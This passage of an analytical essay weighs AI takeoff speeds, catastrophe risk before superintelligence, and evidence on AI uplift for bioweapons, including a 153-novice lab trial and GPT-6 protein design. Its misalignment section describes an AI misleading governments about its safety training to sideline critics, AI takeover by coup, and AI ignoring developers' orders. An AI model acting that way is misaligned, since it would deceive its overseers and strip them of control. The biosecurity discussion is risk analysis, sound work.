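| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; surprise if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | Very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6–12 months |

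Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probability estimates matters less than it seems, because even a 10–20% chance is enough to justify planning. Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that gains from software alone would continue through many rounds of improvement. The mixed estimates of returns to software research support his doubt more than Kokotajlo's confidence, though METR's findings should lead both of them to expect faster progress.

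Christiano's position is the most striking because he is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff in AI ability. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz reports that he also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His warning is consistent with his old view that weaker systems come first, as they have. It is harder to reconcile with his economic test, because world output is nowhere near doubling over four years. If AI transformed the economy in 2027, the takeoff would be fast by that test.

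### Why a year of faster progress can't settle it

Nobody can confirm an intelligence explosion from its early stages. Ord shows why with a general growth equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule linking ability, A, to the speed of progress. The time needed to rise from one level to another is the sum of dA/f(A) over every small step dA between them. Growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if that sum stays finite as A rises without limit. Observers see only the part of the sum up to the present level, which is finite under every rule. Whether the whole sum is finite depends on levels that no AI has reached.

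Growth rules can also be almost impossible to tell apart even when they lead to very different outcomes. If f(A) is A log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes vertical, whereas if f(A) is A(log A)^1.1, it does. With natural logarithms, when A is 1,000, the second rule gives progress only about 21% faster than the first. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace over a single year range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, which is far too wide a range to detect such a difference. Ord adds that fast growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which can follow an explosive path closely for a long time before it levels off.

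The same problem affects the more practical question of whether progress will keep speeding up over the next few years. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. A gain of 29 points in one year could then reflect a single jump of 14 points on top of the old pace, a lasting change to a faster pace, or a pace that started at 15 points a year and more than triples every year.

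| Months since October 2025 | One jump, then the old pace | Constant new pace | Pace that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 63 |
| 24 | 44 | 58 | 125 |

The three paths reach the same total by different routes, and a handful of models with uncertain scores may not be enough to distinguish them. By the end of the second year, however, the paths are very far apart. The most useful observation would therefore be whether Anthropic's index gains roughly 15, 30 or 100 points between October 2026 and October 2027, provided the benchmarks can still measure the gain and training compute doesn't grow unusually fast. It would also help to see whether the figure for all developers rises from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9. If it stays at 1.4, Anthropic's result may partly reflect how the company tests its models.

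Researchers could test whether AI can invent methods, and not only carry them out, by repeating Epoch AI's experiment with human methods too new for any model to have read about. If AI went from achieving 15% of the human gain to achieving most of it, that would be strong evidence for Patel's argument. Results that stayed near 15% for several model generations would count against it.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, suggests a harder test, asking how much progress would slow if a leading company lost all its technical staff. She counts AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone comes when AI can make any progress at all without people. A company could approximate this test by leaving one research project entirely to AI for a few months and comparing the results with a project that people direct. Sarma and colleagues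 propose simpler signals. They would revise any assumption of a long wait once AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research, or could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Anthropic's 26% in August was about halfway to the first threshold, if it measures roughly the same thing.

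## Why would a gradual path make weaker AI systems a catastrophic risk?

People who worry about AI often treat the automation of AI research as the point where the real danger begins. Smith, who thinks this may be the wrong focus, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. A gradual takeoff gives a reason to worry earlier. If AI passes through many weaker stages on its way to superintelligence, one of those stages could be enough for a catastrophe. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

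1. Killing a very large number of people takes only some abilities, not superiority in all of them.
2. In a gradual takeoff, AI gains those abilities before it becomes superintelligent.
3. Many people can then use them during an interim period, the time between the first AI that could help cause a catastrophe and the first superintelligence.
4. A catastrophe could therefore happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

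Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a threshold for catastrophe. It defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. The argument here doesn't depend on extinction, which is much harder to cause.

The conclusion is only that such a catastrophe could happen. How likely it is depends on how long the interim period lasts, whether anyone tries to cause it, and how well everyone else is prepared.

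### Mass death takes only some abilities

The bacterium that caused the Black Death had no intelligence, yet it killed between a third and half of the people in Europe. Because a pathogen copies itself, someone who released one wouldn't need an army or a plan for ruling the survivors. Taking over the world is much harder. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith points out that an AI would need to control mining, chip fabrication, data centres and robot factories before it could safely do without people. He thinks that is years away, and worries most about AI-assisted bioterrorism.

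Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, imagines an angry teenager in 2029 who finds a language model whose safeguards somebody has removed. The model isn't one of the best of its day. The teenager asks it for a virus that would destroy humanity, and it designs candidates and finds a laboratory willing to make them. Most of the designs fail, but a few work. The model has no aims of its own and only follows the teenager's instructions.

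This scenario requires neither superintelligence nor a very reliable AI. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Smith said that driving a car down the street takes much more reliability than killing the world. A driver has to avoid every serious mistake, while an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

But "only some abilities" may still be a lot, because an attacker has to complete every stage, and an AI that is brilliant at one doesn't make up for being useless at another. Smith also says he is no expert in biology, and Smith and Naam (2026) acknowledge in *AI biosecurity* that a number of biologists have pushed back. One critic they cite, Sam Rodriques, argues that people shouldn't talk about AI-engineered bioweapons as the literal end of the world. Kevin Esvelt, who works on evolutionary engineering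 at MIT, replied that a scientist's failure to see a way to do it doesn't prove that nobody could. Esvelt's logic is right, but it doesn't show that a way exists.

Materials can also matter more than intelligence. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks civilisation would probably not have survived that discovery in anything like its present form. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and advice from an AI wouldn't supply them. The claim that weaker AI could enable mass death is therefore much stronger for weapons where the main obstacle is knowledge than for those where it is a rare material.

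### Those abilities come before superintelligence

A superintelligence would have nearly every intellectual ability, including those that help someone kill on a large scale. These dangerous abilities are therefore likely to arrive before superintelligence or with it. In a sudden takeoff they would arrive at almost the same time as superintelligence, while in a gradual one they would arrive earlier. The definition of a gradual takeoff doesn't specify how much earlier.

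Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that before any AI can build nanotechnology and overpower humanity in one step, as Yudkowsky had described, other AI systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He considers Yudkowsky's scenario very unlikely. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, he argues, and this training weeds out systems that hold back, so by the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, some earlier AI will have done something slightly less impressive. Smith adds that a deadly virus would probably be easier to make than self-replicating machines.

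Christiano's "or" means that weaker systems might transform research without killing anyone, and better research could provide better protection. Smith is less hopeful. He told Shapira that the economist Chad Jones used to expect the best and worst effects of AI to arrive together, but now expects the worst to come first. There is good reason to expect this in medicine, because a new treatment has to work safely in patients, pass trials and reach people through factories and clinics, while someone who wants to kill people can ignore most of those requirements.

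AI's uneven progress also makes a gap more likely. In mathematics, AI overtook the best people while it was still worse than most professionals at much of their ordinary work. In biology, it matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test by April 2025, about five years before the median expert in one survey had expected. Smith and Naam mention that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it took only weeks.

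These surprises show that experts can badly misjudge when an ability will arrive, but not that every dangerous ability will arrive early. Some of the abilities needed for a devastating weapon could come late, because a computer can check a proof but a biologist usually has to wait for an experiment. Smith and Naam concede that biology differs from mathematics. They argue that because defences take years to build, people should plan for what AI will be able to do once the defences are ready, rather than for what it can do today.

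### The danger could come before any economic boom

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that if weaker AI systems were powerful enough to threaten civilisation, economic signs of that power might come too late. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could happen without any deaths at the time. He thinks this point will probably come before AI raises world economic growth to a noticeably higher level, such as 9% a year.

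One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that AI can't take over most of the world's work until it is cheaper than the people who do it, but a single AI that guided a political faction might be worth a million dollars a day. Another is that new products take time to design, test and manufacture, and they have to compete with established companies, whereas conquest can be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Kokotajlo also points out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could noticeably speed up world economic growth.

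His main historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth only picked up strongly around 1850. In the discussion below the essay, Matthew Barnett adds that major new technologies can reduce output at first, while businesses pay to reorganise around them.

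Kokotajlo also argues that if the abilities that matter for power all arrive together, the takeoff is sudden and economic growth is useless as a warning. If they arrive separately, there is no particular reason to expect the ones that help the economy to come first.

Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he replied that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so a new system could speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. He also disputed the historical comparison. Kokotajlo's long list of scenarios doesn't establish whether the boom or the danger comes first either, because someone could make an equally long list in which the boom does. But Kokotajlo is right that there is no necessary link between the two. This matters most for pathogens. An AI could make a lethal attack easier without doing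 any significant share of the world's work, so we can infer very little about that danger from economic growth of 3% a year.

### Many people could have access

While mass killing requires the resources of a state, the number of private individuals who want to do it matters little. Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". They become important when a technology gives them the means.

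The more people have access to this ability, the more likely it is that at least one of them would use it. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could. If only 10,000 specialists have the ability, the chance that even one of them is willing is about 0.1%. If 100 million people have it, about ten would be expected to be willing, and at least one almost certainly would be.

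AI abilities spread quickly because their price falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running AI as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, fell about 500-fold in under three years. An ability that first appears in an expensive and closely guarded system could soon be available to almost anyone, so Smith's teenager doesn't need one of the best models. The length of the interim period therefore matters. If superintelligence came a few weeks after the first dangerous system, hardly anyone outside the leading companies would have had time to use that system.

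The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that everyone with access to the AI can complete an attack. Many would give up, make mistakes or get caught. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and the nuclear record so far supports his view. When Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew no private group had ever had one. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties, but mostly to the luck that bombs are hard to build.

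Developers can also refuse dangerous requests and limit who uses their best systems. They lose that control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies. It is therefore reasonable to assume wide access to openly released models, but much less reasonable for models that stay on a company's own computers. A catastrophe doesn't require wide access, however, since one hostile government or one AI could be enough to cause it.

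### Misuse and misaligned AI

A weaker AI system could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, the AI helps a person who wants to do harm. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it could do great harm even if no one wanted it to.

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger from misaligned AI but can increase the danger from misuse. Smith told Shapira that "a genie is more dangerous than a god". He was using "genie" to mean an enormously powerful AI that has no will of its own and does whatever anyone asks. He changed his mind because he expects AI to reach that stage well before it has stable aims. He hadn't realised how long AI agents could work alone while still following a person's instructions.

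Smith even finds it reassuring when agents disobey, partly because a disobedient AI might refuse a murderous order. He compares such an AI to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. He also argues that misbehaviour alerts society while the damage is still small. The first reason is weaker, because an AI that ignores a murderer's orders may ignore its developers' orders too.

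Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment. In the scenario Smith ranks second, an AI misreads an innocent instruction and causes a disaster. People can also make an AI misaligned on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of ChaosGPT, an attempt made shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

A misaligned AI could be dangerous long before it was superintelligent. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith imagines AI writing all the software for farm machinery while people gradually lose the skill to repair it. If the software then stopped working, harvests would fail and people would starve. He doesn't consider this the most likely disaster, because no company has a monopoly on AI and people could probably get another company's system to fix the problem.

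Kokotajlo describes a quieter route, in which a misaligned AI only has to neutralise the people who might stop it. It could do this by helping to persuade governments and companies that its safety training had worked and that its critics were too cautious. Many powerful people would already believe that, so the AI would only have to support one side of an existing argument. The critics were a tiny group when he wrote this in 2020. They are now more numerous and harder to ignore, but this route still requires much less power than defeating every army would.

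Smith expects AI to rely on human physical labor for years. If so, a misaligned AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to keep most people alive, at least until robots could do their work. A suicidal attacker has no such reason, so until then mass death seems more likely to come from misuse, while the main danger from misaligned AI is that people lose control.

Christiano nevertheless thinks AI systems are much more likely to disempower humanity deliberately and permanently than people are to destroy themselves with dangerous physical technologies. He thinks the takeover could be an abrupt coup, and that less than a year could pass between AI that only helps with research and AI that controls everything. Smith thinks people are more likely to destroy themselves with these technologies, because he doesn't see why a superintelligence would want to kill people.

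They are partly talking about different outcomes. Christiano is comparing ways humanity could permanently lose its future. A pandemic that killed two billion people would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, but billions of survivors could still shape what came next. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano about the most likely permanent disaster and still expect misuse to cause the first mass deaths.

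### How a small annual risk adds up

Suppose the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe starts at 1.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is 0.985^10, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of at least one.

The risk is unlikely to stay constant, because defences improve and dangerous abilities spread. If h(t) is the annual rate of risk after t years, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is

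P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the rate over the whole period. If defences halve the rate every three years, h(t) = 0.015 × 2^(−t/3), and the ten-year risk is about 6%. If abilities spread faster than defences improve and the rate doubles every three years, the ten-year risk is about 45%.

| Length of interim period | Rate halves every three years | Constant rate | Rate doubles every three years |
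|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3 years | 3.2% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 years | 5.7% | 13.9% | 44.5% |

The trend makes almost no difference over three months but a very large one over ten years. In the halving case, the total risk would never exceed 6.3%, however long the interim period lasted. More than half of the ten-year risk in that case falls in the first three years, so a defence that arrives in the eighth year would prevent very little of it.

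The formula also leaves out how events along the way could change the rate. A failed attack, for example, could lower it by frightening governments into action or raise it by inspiring imitators.

### Will the defenders keep up?

Smith sees a pattern of growing pains in which powerful new technologies do terrible damage before people learn to control them. Industrial warfare killed tens of millions of people in the early 1940s, and the world went on to build about 70,000 nuclear warheads before governments agreed to cut their arsenals. This resembles the halving case, but with a long delay. The number of warheads didn't peak until the 1980s, some four decades after the first bomb, so a forecast in 1945 that the danger would soon begin to halve would have been wrong.

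Weaker AI systems will help defenders as well as attackers. Smith and Naam expect AI to improve vaccines, treatments and the detection of new diseases, though they think defence is harder in biology than in computing. Programmers can rewrite faulty software until it is nearly impossible to attack, but nobody understands the human body well enough to do the same for it.

Defences may also come too late. In Smith's scenario, AI designs excellent vaccines overnight, but the virus has already infected most people before anyone notices it. He points out that distributing the Covid vaccines took months even after manufacturers knew how to make them. His objection is strong against defences that begin after an attack, but much weaker against those already in place, such as stocks of protective equipment or devices that clean indoor air. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building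 such protections as soon as possible. It also predicts that a great acceleration of technology would raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, which is closer to the doubling case.

Defenders may have better prospects against misaligned AI. Christiano expects AI that can double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research too. Aligned systems could also demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up resources that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Each of these would shorten the dangerous period, so no single heroic act would be necessary. But he warns that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure alone won't force them to solve it in time.

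A gradual path should at least provide warnings. Smith believes people rarely act against a danger until a small version of it has happened. He says the American authorities began to watch fertiliser sales closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, although anyone who knew some chemistry could have foreseen such an attack. But warnings don't guarantee a good response. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the Covid pandemic made him more pessimistic. A pandemic weapon might also provide no useful small-scale warning, since a failed attempt could go unnoticed and a successful one could spread worldwide.

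### Is the interim period too short to matter?

People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept most of this argument and still consider it unimportant. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises a common view among people who work on AI safety, that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence and transform the world very shortly afterwards. If weaker systems are dangerous for only three months, they add only about 0.4% to the risk of catastrophe at the illustrative rate of 1.5% a year.

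That calculation depends on when the interim period begins. It starts with the first AI that could help cause a catastrophe, which may come long before AI research speeds up greatly. Patel, who expects very fast self-improvement, forecasts superintelligence by 2030. If the first dangerous system appeared in 2026, his forecast would still leave about four years, over which a constant annual risk of 1.5% would add up to nearly 6%. The interim period is negligible only if takeoff is quick and today's systems are nearly harmless.

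The annual rate could also be much higher when events move faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the technological changes of the last hundred years took only ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human judgement doesn't speed up with technology, so the effect would be like everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A compressed interim period has fewer days in which someone could attack, but it also leaves less time to notice a danger, agree on a response and build defences.

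Most importantly, a sudden path shifts the risk to superintelligence itself rather than removing it. If q is the chance of a catastrophe during the interim period and s is the chance that superintelligence then causes one, the total risk is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s). Suppose s is 10%, another illustrative figure. At a constant 1.5% a year, a ten-year interim period gives a total of about 23%, and a three-month one gives about 10%. The short path is safer with these figures, but it would be more dangerous if having less time to test and prepare raised s from 10% to more than about 22%.

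The same formula shows why people disagree so much about how much weaker systems matter. In his interview with Shapira, Smith described Yudkowsky's camp as putting the chance of doom from superintelligence at around 90%. At that figure, ten dangerous years beforehand raise the total risk only to 91%. Smith gives superintelligence about a 1% chance of bringing down civilisation, so for him the same ten years bring the total to about 15%, nearly all of it from weaker AI.

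## How much does AI now help someone make a biological weapon?

Whether the interim period has already begun for pathogens depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available help, such as a search engine. An AI system can supply many facts about biology and still provide little uplift, because the person may be able to find the same facts elsewhere or may fail for reasons other than missing facts.

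AI has outscored human experts on written tests since 2025. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, access to AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core work. That trial used mid-2025 models, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

### Four stages and two kinds of tool

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, produce the pathogen, and release it. Failing at one stage usually ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 30% chance of getting through each stage. The overall chance is 0.3^4, or 0.8%. If AI tripled the chance at only one stage, to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 2.4%. If it raised the chance at every stage to 45%, the overall chance would be 4.1%. Modest help with every stage can therefore matter more than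 a lot of help with one, and a study of a single stage can't measure the total effect.

Most tests of whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon cover planning and production. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says that the operational side of bioweapons is less well understood. The article's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made a nerve agent but killed far fewer people with it in 1995 than it could have, because it bungled the release. Although that was a chemical weapon, the gap in testing applies to both chemical and biological weapons, and AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics.

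Two kinds of AI matter here, and they help different people. General language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary words, combine scattered sources, and suggest why an experiment failed. They may help a novice do what trained people can already do. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design biological molecules or sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Such tools may help an expert make something new, but they are hard for outsiders to use. The Transformer article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results.

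AI agents blur this division because they can operate design tools on a person's behalf. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer he expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will run specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Agents can already do part of this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from June 2026, covers a protein-design workflow that included finding structures, generating sequences and checking the designs. OpenAI's model beat every other model on the tasks it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. In another test, it rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, and its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average.

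A novice with such an agent could get a design tool's output without learning to use the tool, but would find it harder to tell whether the output was any good. SecureBio's own scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work (research that could serve good or harmful ends), but that a person still had to make up for the model's limited judgement, and a novice couldn't do that.

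### Better than virologists on paper

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its questions cover troubleshooting practical lab work with viruses, a skill people usually learn through experience. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

Götting told Transformer that the result shocked his team at first, because the test was meant to measure hands-on knowledge. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them. A language model can recall those facts without that experience. If he is right, some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of skill came from the limits of human memory.

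Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% on the same test, and SecureBio found that it outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. One of these tests covers facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know. The model scored 68% on it, about nine points more than OpenAI's previous flagship.

But a troubleshooting test leaves out a lot. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Each question also describes the problem clearly in an expert's vocabulary. Novices would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then carry out the advice themselves. The text-only version covers even less,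 because it omits the 172 of the benchmark's 279 questions that need images.

Newer tests fill some of these gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI introduced them because tests built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday lab work. The tasks are closer to real lab work, but the agent is still interpreting someone else's experiment.

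Giving the AI to novices measures uplift better than testing the model alone, even if the novices only answer questions. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2026 with 57 novices and found that those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the underlying scores were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They also did worse than the models did alone, so a model's test score should not be treated as the uplift it provides.

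Earlier experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them in a table. A 2023 classroom exercise, which had no control group, found that chatbots provided relevant information. In 2024, teams planning a mock attack did no better with a language model and the web than with the web alone. The same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which wasn't statistically significant. In a 2025 trial of Anthropic's models, participants using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high. None of these results shows whether anyone could have carried out the work.

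### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The strongest evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research group, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

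The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the test case. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce the virus. The last was to measure RNA. The researchers gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

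Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. That share was slightly lower with AI than without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

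The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the last row is significant. That row leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

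Other secondary results also lean in the AI group's favor. That group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly lower the success rate and is unlikely to triple it.

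The main result is much less informative than it looks because only nine people completed the core tasks, and with so few, chance could easily hide a real effect. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them, while experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

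About 95% of participants with access to mid-2025 models failed, so the trial rules out the most alarming possibility, that these models could reliably take novices through the whole process in eight weeks. The models could still have doubled a very low success rate, which would matter if a very large number of people tried.

The setting also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make the results too high or too low. Some tasks were easier than the real versions, and participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. But they also couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue beyond eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do.

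### Poor advice or clumsy hands?

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Some observers concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, and that text can't supply it.

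In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, offered a different explanation based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The DNA task began with choosing which of the supplied pieces to use, a step that needed only a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work in their final attempts.

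Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people had received good advice and started lab work with the right plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the success rate for the whole AI group would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

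They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that newer models cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices most. A new model can eliminate wrong answers, but manual skill improves only with practice. They expect that future trials with better models could find more uplift. This inference is reasonable but untested, because the public evidence about how much 2026 models help novices in a laboratory comes from rereading old conversations rather than observing new participants.

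The size of the remaining barrier depends on which skills a person needs. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

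Hong and colleagues' results support part of this. Cell culture was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But only five of the group's 76 members completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. Each basic skill may take weeks to learn, but combining them was far harder than the trial's expert forecasters had expected. A patient attacker might also spend much longer than eight weeks.

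### What about people who already know biology?

Most biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A lack of hands-on skills held back the trial's participants, but a virologist with a grudge already has those skills and can recognise a wrong answer from an AI. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to help with biological threats, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

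In 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped biologists with PhDs write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. This is clearer evidence of uplift than Hong and colleagues' main result, but the test covered only planning, and the judges had to decide from documents alone what would work.

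Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts. In reflections published by METR (2026), one organiser of the novice trial says he or she thinks expert trials are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research close to real weapons needs stricter oversight. The best evidence therefore concerns novices, whom many specialists worry about less than experts. Novices are also the larger group, and the earlier argument about wide access depends on them.

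### GPT-6 and new proteins

Until recently, designing a new protein required a specialised model. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could do it by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each of the five, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

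Specialised models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that make up a protein, and chose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a leading design tool, had a 19% success rate in the paper that introduced it. That figure and GPT-6.2's come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the general model was still behind. In a computer-only test of designing a protein around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model did better, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the standard, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

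GPT-6 did better when modifying existing proteins, which is much easier than designing new ones from scratch. In a second laboratory experiment, it rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) that bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. It also redesigned sections of five antibodies that doctors use as treatments, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound their targets.

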